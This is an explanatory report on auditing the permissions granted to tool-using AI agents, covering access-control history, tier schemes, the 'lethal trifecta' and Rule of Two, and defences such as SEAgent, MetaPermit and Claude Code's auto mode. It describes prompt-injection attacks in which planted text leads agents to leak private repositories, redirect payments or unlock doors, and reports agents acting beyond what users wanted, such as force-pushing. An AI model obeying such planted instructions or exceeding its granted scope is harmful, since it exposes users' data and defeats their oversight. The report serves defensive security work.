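# Auditing tiered permissions granted to AI agents for tools and data

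## What an agent's permissions are and how they can differ from the record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Most tools act on a system that already has accounts and access rules, such as a mail server, a database or a source code repository. A person or an organisation must give the agent permissions before it can do anything there. A permission allows one operation on one resource, such as writing to repository A, and the decision to give it is called a grant. Organisations often grant permissions in tiers, which are named levels of access that run from reading through changing to administering.

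An audit of agent permissions compares the record of what an agent has been granted with what it can do, what its task needs and what it has done. Most of the concepts for this comparison date from the 1960s to the 1980s, when computer scientists had to keep people who shared one machine out of each other's files. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and claimed no new principle for agents. They write that the old principles are harder to apply because the program choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different parties.

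*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that works with GitHub, a service where programmers keep code in repositories and discuss faults and requests as "issues". The assistant connects through GitHub's MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The server offers about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. The user has given the assistant a classic personal access token, a string that GitHub accepts as proof of who is asking. The token works in all 50 repositories the user can access: a public one the user maintains, another public one the user contributes to, and 48 private ones. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, and two read-only tools on that repository are enough to produce it.

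### From a request to a tool call

The program that runs the model, usually called the host, sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model outputs short structured text naming a tool and its arguments, such as "list issues, repository A". That text has no effect until the host passes it to the MCP server, which turns it into an ordinary request to GitHub and attaches the token. GitHub looks up the token, checks whether the user it belongs to may list the issues of repository A, and either returns them or refuses the request. The host adds the response to the model's context, and the model picks its next call.

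The token in this sequence is the agent's credential, which it uses to exercise a grant, and the token's scope is the range of operations it covers. Several programs can stop a call. The host can leave a tool out of the list or ask the user to confirm, and the MCP server can decline the call. GitHub makes the final check, which also applies to requests that reach it by another route. It checks the token, the operation and the repository, but it has no information about the task. If the assistant requests a private repository while summarizing an issue, the request looks like any other from that user. Surapani and colleagues find the same limit in delegated tokens generally. A scope such as "send email" does not specify the recipient, the content or the purpose.

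A list of tools is therefore a poor guide to permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes tool availability, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorisation, which governs what it may do. The server may offer a tool whose calls GitHub will refuse because the token lacks the scope, and the token may cover operations for which the server offers no tool. Each system on the path also makes its own decision, so an agent allowed to read a document in one place may not be allowed to send it to another.

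### Whose identity the agent uses

In the GitHub case, the user has delegated permissions to the assistant, and its requests arrive at GitHub under the user's name. The assistant's token cannot open a repository that is closed to the user. But when the user joins a fifty-first repository, the assistant can reach it too without a new grant, so a record of the assistant's grants may not show this added access.

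Alternatively, an agent can have its own account with separate permissions. Security staff call this a non-human identity, a term that also covers the service accounts ordinary programs have used for years. An administrator can see the agent in a list and withdraw its access without affecting any person's. Parkinson and colleagues cite industry guidance that recommends a dedicated identity for every agent, but add that organisations often find it hard to follow. A general-purpose agent does many kinds of task, so a set of permissions wide enough for all of them is wider than any single task requires.

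Giving an agent its own identity also creates a problem that delegation avoids. If ten people use the agent, the database behind it may receive only the agent's identity, and a person can then use the agent to get data that the database would refuse to give them directly. Surapani and colleagues point out that when credentials identify the running software, the service still needs information about which user and task the software is acting for.

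### The access matrix, and two ways of storing it

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) represents permissions as a table. Each row is a domain, Lampson's term for anything that has its own set of powers, such as one user's programs. Each column is an object to be protected, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the kinds of access the domain has to the object, such as read, write or owner. In a table for the GitHub case, the user's row has entries in 50 repository columns, and the assistant has no row of its own because it uses the user's.

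Lampson also gave rules for changing the table. A domain with owner access to an object can give any domain any kind of access to it. A domain can also pass on an access it holds if the entry has a "copy flag". Lampson introduced the flag because without it nobody could prevent a subordinate program that was still full of bugs from giving access away. The same concern applies when an agent can start other agents.

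Because of such rules, a single cell does not determine what someone can access. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking O'Hara's entry for the file, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. An agent that can change a repository's access settings may be able to gain every other permission on it, whatever the agent's current entry contains.

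Most cells of a real matrix are empty, so systems store only the filled ones, either by column or by row. Storing by column gives each object an access control list of those who may use it, and storing by row gives each domain a set of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that is sufficient proof of its holder's right to the object it names. Access lists make it easy to see who can reach a given repository, but an auditor of agents usually starts with one agent and needs to find everything it can reach. Where services keep access lists, the auditor has to assemble that agent's row from many columns.

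*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, though textbooks often present them that way. Two of its reasons matter for agents. First, somebody has to keep the names on an access list up to date, so systems built on these lists tend to use stable names like user accounts, which is why the assistant has no row of its own. Capability systems distinguish one running program from another. Second, a capability both identifies a resource and authorises its use, whereas with an access list the program names the resource and the system looks up the rights separately. GitHub's classic token falls between the two designs. It works for whoever presents it, as a capability does, but the model supplies the repository's name separately, as an argument.

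To avoid filling in cells one by one, administrators attach permissions to a role and assign people or programs to it. GitHub's repository roles, for instance, range from Read to Admin. A tier works in much the same way for agents. Roles keep the record short, but adding a permission to a role changes what all its holders can do, and the change doesn't appear in any individual grant.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

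The standard rule for how much a program should be able to do is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder included among eight design principles. It says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. Their second reason is directly relevant to auditors. If few programs hold a privilege, there are fewer to examine when someone suspects it has been misused. Practice has fallen far short of the principle. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged.

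Excess access is dangerous even in a program that nobody has broken into. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company also gave the compiler permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system opened it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

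Hardy could not blame the code that wrote the output, because it had been correct until the company added the licence. The compiler ran with authority from both the user who started it and the company that installed it, and it could not indicate which one it was using for each file. Tymshare's engineers added a system call for choosing between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's own remedy was to use capabilities. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the company gives it a capability for the statistics file alone. An auditor who had checked the destructive write against the compiler's licence would have found that the licence permitted it.

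Agents are exposed to the same failure through prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. Parkinson and colleagues recount a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository, where strangers can write issues, led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The agent's token covered the private repositories, and a token limited to reading the public one would have prevented the attack.

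The problem looks harder to fix in an agent than in Hardy's compiler. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output at different places in the code, so a programmer could in principle attach the right authority to each. As Zhou and Zhang observe, an agent's control flow comes from a context that mixes instructions with outside observations. A programmer therefore has no line of code at which to separate the authorities.

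### Permission and authority

The compiler's user overwrote the billing file without having permission to write to it. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) distinguish permission, which is a right of direct access, from authority, which covers every effect a program can cause, either directly or through other programs it may interact with. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file but still has no permission to. His authority comes from both the arrangement of permissions (Alice can read the file and can talk to Bob) and Alice's behaviour.

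That dependence on behaviour limits what anyone can conclude from access settings alone. An auditor can reliably conclude that Bob can never read the file if no chain of permitted contacts leads from him to it, but if a chain exists, the settings show only that he might. Knowing how the programs along the chain behave can reduce this uncertainty, and may reduce it considerably for a short fixed program. An analyst can predict much less about how a language model will behave. Parkinson and colleagues treat the model, everything in its context and the tool servers as potentially adversarial. This is cautious, but it leaves an auditor with a long list of possible effects that may never occur.

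The authority a program needs also depends on how it receives its instructions. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names as text, so it has to run with the user's access to the whole file system to open whatever files the user might name. When the user redirects the input and output of "cat", the shell opens the two files first and passes on only those, and "cat" needs no other access to produce the same copy. The coding assistant resembles "cp" because it receives the name of a repository and a token that works for all 50. Miller and Shapiro consider it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle calls for least permission or least authority. For an audit, least authority is the safer reading because it limits the effects an agent can cause, and people are harmed by those effects.

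### Four sets of permissions

If each permission is a pair of one operation and one resource, an agent's situation comes down to four sets of such pairs.

Nominal permissions are those the record, policy or tool description gives the agent. Effective permissions are everything the agent can cause to happen, directly or through tools, credentials and other agents. A list of them describes what Miller and Shapiro call authority. Required permissions are those the task needs. Exercised permissions are those somebody has observed the agent using.

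The grant register records who granted which permission to which agent, for what purpose and until when. Suppose its only entry for the coding assistant is "read issues, repository A". Subtracting one set from another then gives four findings, each of which calls for a different response.

| Difference | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective minus nominal | Unrecorded access | The token can write to a private repository that the register omits |
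| Nominal minus effective | A grant that does not work | The token has expired, and GitHub refuses to list the issues |
| Effective minus required | Excess permissions | The assistant can close issues when it only has to summarise them |
| Exercised minus nominal | A breach of the record, or a fault in it | The log shows a change to repository B, for which the register has no grant |

The first two rows make up the permission gap, which is the difference, in either direction, between the permissions on record and those the agent actually has. Excess is separate from this gap, because if an administrator adds "close issues" to the register, the record becomes accurate but the assistant still has more permissions than it needs. The last row does not show who is at fault, because the change to repository B may be an intrusion or work that the user approved and nobody recorded.

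An agent can use only the permissions that are effective at the time, so using one that is missing from the record shows that it had unrecorded access at that moment. A log with no such use doesn't rule out unrecorded access, because an agent may hold it for years without using it.

Required permissions are the hardest of the four to determine, because they depend on how the agent does the task. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an assistant preparing a report can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, and only the second plan needs permission to disclose them. An auditor who infers the required permissions from what the agent did will include any that only a wasteful plan needed.

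Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a mechanism that wrongly refuses access is found quickly, while one that wrongly allows it may go unnoticed in normal use. A user whose assistant cannot list the issues will complain the same day, but if the assistant can write to 48 private repositories and never does, nobody will complain.

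## Sorting tools, data and actions into tiers

The coding assistant's roughly 40 tools and 50 repositories form about 2,000 tool-repository pairs. No owner will decide on each pair separately, and nobody could check 2,000 decisions. A tier scheme groups the pairs by the harm a mistake or attack involving them could cause, so the owner decides once per group.

### Properties to sort by

Most schemes first sort actions by what they do to a resource, separating reading from changing. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels tools as read, write or execute, where "execute" covers actions that trigger something, such as sending a message or making a payment. It counts deletion as writing, so the three classes do not distinguish editing data from deleting it.

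A scheme therefore also has to account for whether someone can undo the action. A developer can reverse a faulty commit with another commit but can't recall a sent email. Ji and colleagues give their highest sensitivity rating to operations that may cause irreversible harm, lose money or endanger someone. Parkinson and colleagues note that a disclosure can happen in seconds, so a time limit on access does little to prevent it. They would forbid permissions whose misuse cannot be undone, or ask for approval at every use.

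A tool's tier should depend as much on the data it handles as on the action it takes. A tool that returns health records, schedules or passwords needs stricter treatment than one that returns a weather forecast, even though both only read data. The tier should also depend on whether the action reaches outsiders. A comment on a public issue tracker adds only a few lines of text, but strangers can read it immediately and may keep copies after the user deletes it.

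Actions that change permissions belong in the top tier because they can enable all the others, but they are not always easy to recognise. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a control system that stops agents in every tier from changing where Git, the version control program, looks for hooks, which are scripts it runs automatically. The operating system treats this change as an ordinary write to a configuration file, but the change can let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

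Some tools can do several of these things. A shell runs whatever command the agent types, so it can read, change, delete and send, and it belongs in the highest of those tiers unless another program restricts the commands. The same file-reading tool is harmless in a public repository but can expose secrets in a private one, so tiers should apply to each combination of tool and resource rather than to the tool alone.

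### Five existing schemes

GitHub and AWS, Amazon's cloud service, built their permission schemes for people and ordinary programs. GitHub gives each user a role in a repository, and AWS assigns every action one of five access levels. Madatha's system, Rel(AI)Build, gives each coding agent one of five tiers. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime (the program that carries out an agent's tool calls) with four permission modes. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for personal agents whose PermissionBridge component requires explicit authorisation before high-risk operations, which in effect creates two tiers.

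| Scheme | Tiers | What a tier contains | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub roles | Read, Triage, Write, Maintain, Admin | All that a user may do in one repository, from least access to most | GitHub, at each request |
| AWS access levels | List, Read, Tagging, Write, Permissions management | Single actions of one kind | AWS enforces the policy that allows an action; the level only describes it |
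| Rel(AI)Build | readonly, scribe, operations, specialist, orchestrator | An agent's tools: reading and searching; writing in declared paths; Git and deployment work with a shell; coding with a shell; everything | Checks at installation, then whatever the coding tool enforces |
| Agentao | read-only, plan, workspace-write, full-access | Calls allowed in the current mode: inspection; planning without side effects; controlled edits in the project; ordinary operations | The runtime, before each call |
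| SemaClaw | High-risk operations and the rest | Single operations | The runtime, which waits for authorisation before a high-risk operation |

"Read" means different things in different rows. GitHub's Read role limits everything a user can do in the repository, whereas AWS's Read level describes a single action. An AWS policy can combine Read actions with permissions management, so an auditor has to look for the highest level in the whole policy.

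Enforcement differs more than the names do. Rel(AI)Build checks an agent's definition when someone installs it and refuses a definition that breaks its tier's rules. After installation, enforcement depends on the coding tool. Madatha reports that Claude Code rejects calls outside an agent's list of tools, that Cursor screens shell commands, and that Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro have little or no enforcement of the agent's definition. A readonly agent is therefore restricted in Claude Code but may be readonly in name only in the last four. The top three tiers all include a shell, so the differences between their other tools probably restrict little.

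Few developers declare permission limits for their agents. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories and found permission boundaries in fewer than 1%, compared with 33% of automated workflow files. The estimate is rough because it is based on 31 true positives from a parser that Madatha calls fragile.

Agentao checks every call, and the order of the checks affects what each mode allows. It first denies anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions. In read-only mode, it then denies every tool not marked read-only. Next it applies any denials set for that run, then the host application's rules, and then the mode's rules. If no rule matches, it allows the call unless the tool's entry requires confirmation, in which case it asks the user.

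Under this procedure, a host rule that allows file writes would override plan mode's ban on writing, because the runtime reaches the host's rule first. Read-only mode avoids this problem because it has its own earlier check, but that check depends on how developers have marked the tools. If a developer has marked a tool as read-only but it can write, the call passes the check. An auditor who knows only the name of the mode cannot tell whether either problem has occurred.

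### Why one ladder is not enough

When permissions are ranked in a single order, each tier includes everything below it, so the ranking doesn't work for two permissions when neither includes the other. Suppose one agent reads private source code and another writes drafts in a public repository. A ranking that runs from reading to administering puts the first agent lower, though a leak of the code could do far more harm than a bad draft. Ranking private reading above writing would also give the first agent permission to write.

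Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting permissions at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. They deliberately leave confidentiality out of the weights, so reading private data gets the same weight as any other read, and a separate label records that the data are sensitive.

Computer scientists who worked on military security in the 1970s faced the same difficulty, and Dorothy Denning described the solution as a lattice. In a lattice, some elements rank above others, but two elements need not be comparable. Any two have a lowest element that ranks at or above both and a highest element that ranks at or below both. An agent's permissions can be arranged this way by giving each one two labels, one for the action and one for the data. A permission ranks at or above another only if it does so on both labels. Then (read, private) and (write, public) are not comparable, and the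 lowest pair above both is (write, private). An agent that needs the first two permissions but must be assigned a single tier therefore gets at least (write, private), which also lets it write private data, though it does not need to.

In Denning's lattice, information may move to a class of the same or higher rank, but not to a lower one. The Bell-LaPadula model, also from the 1970s, turns this into two rules for secrecy: a program may not read data above its level or write to a place below it. The Biba model reverses these rules to protect integrity, keeping less trustworthy information out of more trustworthy places. The coding assistant could violate secrecy by copying private code into a public issue, and integrity by letting a stranger's text in an issue decide what it changes.

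These rules, if applied strictly, would stop much of the work people want from an agent. An assistant that had read a private file could not write to a public repository for the rest of the session, and one that had read a stranger's bug report could not fix the bug. Designers therefore tend to forbid narrower combinations.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

The best-known dangerous combination, which security writers call the "lethal trifecta", is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to send them the private data. This attack fails if any one of the three is missing. A scheme that sorts calls one at a time will miss the combination, because each part is ordinary on its own and no single call contains all three.

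Meta has turned this into the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session. Parkinson and colleagues write these as *U* for untrusted input, *S* for sensitive data and *X* for an external or state-changing channel. *X* is broader than the trifecta's outward channel because it also covers actions that do damage without sending anything out.

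The check has to cover the whole session, because an agent keeps what it has read in its context after it loses access to the source. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, once an agent has held a permission with a given property, the session keeps that property, and any agents the first one starts inherit it. They illustrate this with a small simulation, using parameters chosen for the purpose. An agent summarising public issues encounters a planted instruction and starts reading private repositories. At minute 96 it asks to open a pull request (a proposed change that others can see) on a public repository, and the system refuses. By minute 111 the agent has lost access to all the private repositories. It asks again at minute 125, and the system refuses again because the private code may still be in the agent's context.

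The same mechanism also blocks legitimate work. A user who wants the assistant to move private code into a public repository needs an exception from the owner, or a trusted step that cleans the material for a separate session. A new session does not help if the agent has to read the same material again. The properties also cannot follow data after the agent passes it to an unrelated party.

Two properties can be enough to do harm. Ji and colleagues describe a household agent that reads messages left by guests and can also open the front door. To obey a message telling it to open the door, the agent needs untrusted input and a channel that changes something, but no sensitive data. The Rule of Two would allow this unless the owner had labelled the lock as sensitive. It is better to treat the rule as a minimum and add rules for particular pairs.

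### Labels fixed in advance

Someone has to attach these properties to every tool, and the result is only as good as the labels. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to apply such labels under mandatory access control, an arrangement in which a central policy decides and individual programs cannot set it aside. Each tool gets five labels:

| Label | Values |
|---|---|
| Object | local, external, physical |
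| Action | read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity of the operation | low, moderate, high |
| Privacy of the output | general, personal |
| Integrity of the output | trusted, unfiltered |

While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which users, agents, databases and tools have passed information to which others. Its rules forbid certain paths through the graph. One rule denies any path from an external tool with unfiltered output to a moderate- or high-sensitivity tool that writes or executes. Another denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity, no matter how many agents are in between. In one test case, an outside supplier's search agent asks a trusted agent to unlock the front door, and SEAgent blocks the unlocking because the request began with the search agent.

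SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, including harmful calls that the rule writers did not foresee. For example, the rule against leaking personal data names the tool that sends email but does not cover comments on public issues, which could also leak the data.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, which has 74 tools, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent. No attack from either collection succeeded against SEAgent. The researchers described the test as one of protection "given proper labels", and people had corrected the labels beforehand, so the result is evidence for the rules but not for the labelling. They measured the effect on ordinary work with a different benchmark, API-Bank, rather than AgentDojo, where a user may well want the agent to act on something it has just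 read.

On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, which were 5% of those that used three or more tools, and none that used one or two. In both cases, its rule on unfiltered content stopped the agent from recording health data or booking an appointment after it had consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these errors in a real deployment, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, the new label would also let an attacker's edit reach the same health and booking tools.

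To test whether a model could do the labelling, OpenAI's o1 and human annotators independently labelled 80 tools. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 1.00 for the object of the operation, 0.92 for integrity, 0.89 for the action, 0.87 for privacy and 0.77 for sensitivity. Sensitivity requires the most judgement of these labels, and three of SEAgent's basic rules depend on it to decide which actions to stop. For a tool that opens web pages, which can lead a user to a phishing site, o1 chose low sensitivity and the annotators chose moderate. With o1's label, rules that stop only more sensitive actions would never apply to that tool.

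### Labels inferred for each call

A label on a tool cannot separate a good use of the tool from a bad one. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. The agent finds a note among her transactions in which Eve tells it to send the money to Eve instead. Both transfers use the same tool with the same sensitivity, and only Alice's request shows which one is legitimate.

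In MetaPermit a language model answers five questions about each proposed call, choosing from a fixed set of answers:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Is the risk high or low?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Does the request justify the arguments, such as the recipient of a payment?

The first two answers depend only on the user's request, so text planted elsewhere should not affect them. Ordinary code then checks nine rules in order and applies the first that matches. For the transfer to Eve, the model finds that the tool serves the goal but the recipient does not match the request, so the fourth rule denies the call. The last rule denies the call if no earlier rule matches or the model's output is malformed, which is the opposite of SEAgent's default.

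Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases on each of two models. With Qwen3-235B, 26.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MetaPermit. With MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit cut the rate from 2.9% to 0.08%, or six cases, and the authors found on inspection that the agent had not carried out the attack in any of them. On the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1.5% of attacks still succeeded with MetaPermit, so the protection depends partly on the model that gives the answers.

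MetaPermit also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack, from 62% without a defence to 50% with Qwen3-235B. The drop was much larger on the GitHub tasks, which are closest to the work of the coding assistant. Completion of these tasks fell from 69% to 19% with Qwen3-235B and from 54% to 30% with MiniMax-M2.7. Under either of two competing defences, the agent completed fewer than 10% of them with either model. Open-ended coding work seems to need many calls that are hard to justify from the user's first request alone.

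The answers also vary from run to run. MiniMax-M2.7 was given each of 50 queries 20 times, and all five answers stayed the same in all 20 runs for only 6% of the queries. The final decision stayed the same for 42%, which is higher because the rules often give the same result for different sets of answers. When the model decided directly whether to allow the call, its decision stayed the same for 32%. Fixed rules make the decision more stable, but an auditor who repeated the check could still get a different result for more than half of the queries.

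Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rules cannot verify the model's answers. In one test, they gave the model 95 malicious calls along with text that revealed the rules and specified which answers to give. In 17% of cases, the model changed its answer on risk to one that favoured the attacker, but every call was still blocked because its arguments did not match the request.

A wrong label in SEAgent affects every use of the tool until someone corrects it, but anyone can find it by reading the list. A wrong answer in MetaPermit affects one call and may not recur, and an auditor can find it only if the system saved the answers. Fixed labels are the better basis for setting tiers because an owner can approve them before the agent starts. Judging each call is more useful as an additional check on whether a permitted tool is doing what the user asked.

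### Eight tools of the coding assistant

Suppose the coding assistant has the eight tools below, and let D be the public repository its user contributes to. The scheme sorts actions into four tiers, and the last two columns record the properties needed to apply the Rule of Two.

| Tool | Tier | In a public repository | In a private repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| List issues | Read | Untrusted input | Sensitive data |
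| Read a file | Read | Untrusted input | Sensitive data |
| Comment on an issue | Change | Outward channel | None |
| Push a commit | Change | Outward channel | None |
| Open a pull request | Change | Outward channel | None |
| Delete a repository | Delete | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Add a collaborator | Administer | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Make a private repository public | Administer | Does not apply | Forbidden |

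Each of the last three tools is dangerous on its own. Parkinson and colleagues likewise forbid deletion and administrative changes outright in their example. Making a repository public shows why administrative actions rank above ordinary changes, since a single call publishes everything in the repository.

The forbidden combination consists of actions from the two lower tiers. The assistant lists the issues in D, reads a file in a private repository and comments on an issue in D. On a ladder, an agent cleared for the Change tier may do all three. Under the Rule of Two, the session has untrusted input after the first call and sensitive data after the second, so the system refuses the comment. If the assistant never opens a private repository, it can read the issues and reply to them.

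The owner decides whether a write to a private repository counts as a state-changing channel. The table follows Parkinson and colleagues, who count only writes to public repositories. This lets the assistant read a public bug report and fix the same bug in private code, but a planted instruction could also lead it to damage that code. If every write counted, the rule would prevent the damage but also block the fix.

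A single wrong label would undo the protection. Someone might label the comment tool as a text edit with no outward channel because it only adds text to an issue. The system would then record only two properties for the session and allow the comment that publishes the private file.

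## Fitting the tier to the task and approving exceptions

A tier limits what an agent may do, but the access an agent needs changes from task to task. The coding assistant can summarise issues with read access alone, but it needs write access if the user then asks it to fix a failing build, and the next task may involve a different repository. The owner can grant broad access that covers all of this work, grant narrow access and approve each extension, or use software that works out new permissions for every task.

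| Arrangement | Exposure | Interruptions | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad standing grant | Everything in the grant, during every task | None | None for lack of permission |
| Narrow grant with approvals | The narrow grant and whatever people approve | One for each step outside the grant | Those where nobody answers or someone wrongly refuses |
| Permissions computed for each task | What the software grants, including its mistakes | None, unless it refers missing permissions to a person | Those where the software leaves out a needed permission |

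Parkinson and colleagues write that common deployments either give an agent broad access or give it narrow access and ask the user to approve more. They expect that users who face repeated requests will approve large increases in access just to get on with their work. The agent would then have nearly as much access as under a broad grant, and the user would still have to answer the prompts.

### What a high approval rate shows

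Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Users therefore could not start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. They accepted 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%.

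A high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a user who read every prompt and refused only the dangerous commands would also approve 97%. To tell careful users from careless ones, someone has to know which commands were dangerous and how users responded to them.

Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results are much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. But the testers were not working on their own code and had little at stake, so people protecting their employer's database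 might do better.

Users are more critical of some other requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. Users may reject many plans because they want the work done differently, not because they see a danger, so the rate isn't evidence that reviewing plans prevents harm.

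Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover a whole interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. An auditor who finds "narrow grant, user approves exceptions" in the register therefore also has to read the user's settings, because the user may have approved every exception in advance with a single line.

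### Automatic approval

Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may go ahead. File reads and searches skip the classifier and run automatically. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. Auto mode also ignores any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run.

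The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the classifier, and removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A quick first check blocks any doubtful action, and the classifier then reasons at greater length about only the blocked actions. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. Claude Code prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

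In March, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

- Of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.
- Of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it let 17% through.
- Of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, it let 5.7% through.

The 17% miss rate matters most for permissions, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

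If 0.4% of ordinary calls are wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, a session with 100 ordinary calls has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block. The agent can usually recover by trying something else, so the user may never notice.

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from its study of testers, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had stopped. Both allowed another 110. But the study compares auto mode with people who click through prompts. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

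These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and some of its other comparisons are weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, no attack succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, which left almost no room for improvement.

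### Computing permissions for each task

An approval check, whether by a person or a model, comes after the agent proposes an action. Task-scoped permissions take effect earlier, by withholding credentials that the task should not need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested such a system on 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments.

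The system grants a permission only if three checks allow it. A role ceiling lists everything the agent's department may use. A classifier reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. Finally, fixed rules remove one permission from certain dangerous pairs, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company. The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to run on an organisation's own machines. The recommended configuration requires the classifier's confidence to be at least 80% for the riskiest permissions but only 40% for the least risky.

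Noyan weighted each permission at 3, 2 or 1 by risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions has an exposure of 31 points. On the 100 held-out test tasks, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of this exposure, and the full system removed 84.4%. Under the full system, agents kept an average of about 4.9 points per task, of which about 0.5 came from permissions the task did not need.

The system was worse at granting the permissions that tasks needed. In 23% of tasks it withheld at least one, so the agent would have failed or had to ask for more. The 84.4% reduction in exposure includes these wrongly withheld permissions, and a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

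Before the tests, Noyan set two conditions for deploying the classifier. It had to leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and its precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct, averaged over the 15 types) had to be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, left 11% of tasks without a needed permission, compared with 21% for RoBERTa-large at the same thresholds. However, it granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large.

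Better classifiers may not solve this, because some of the permissions are too coarse. The permission to read databases, which covers harmless tables as well as confidential ones, accounted for a third of the excess risk. The fixed rules were also too coarse. They had no effect while the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair of permissions. When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the rules to the role ceilings, they reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the pair. Noyan concludes that such rules should apply when an agent tries to use the second permission, not when it receives both.

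All 600 tasks were harmless, so the results do not show how the system performs under attack. An attacker who can change the task description may be able to get extra permissions from the classifier.

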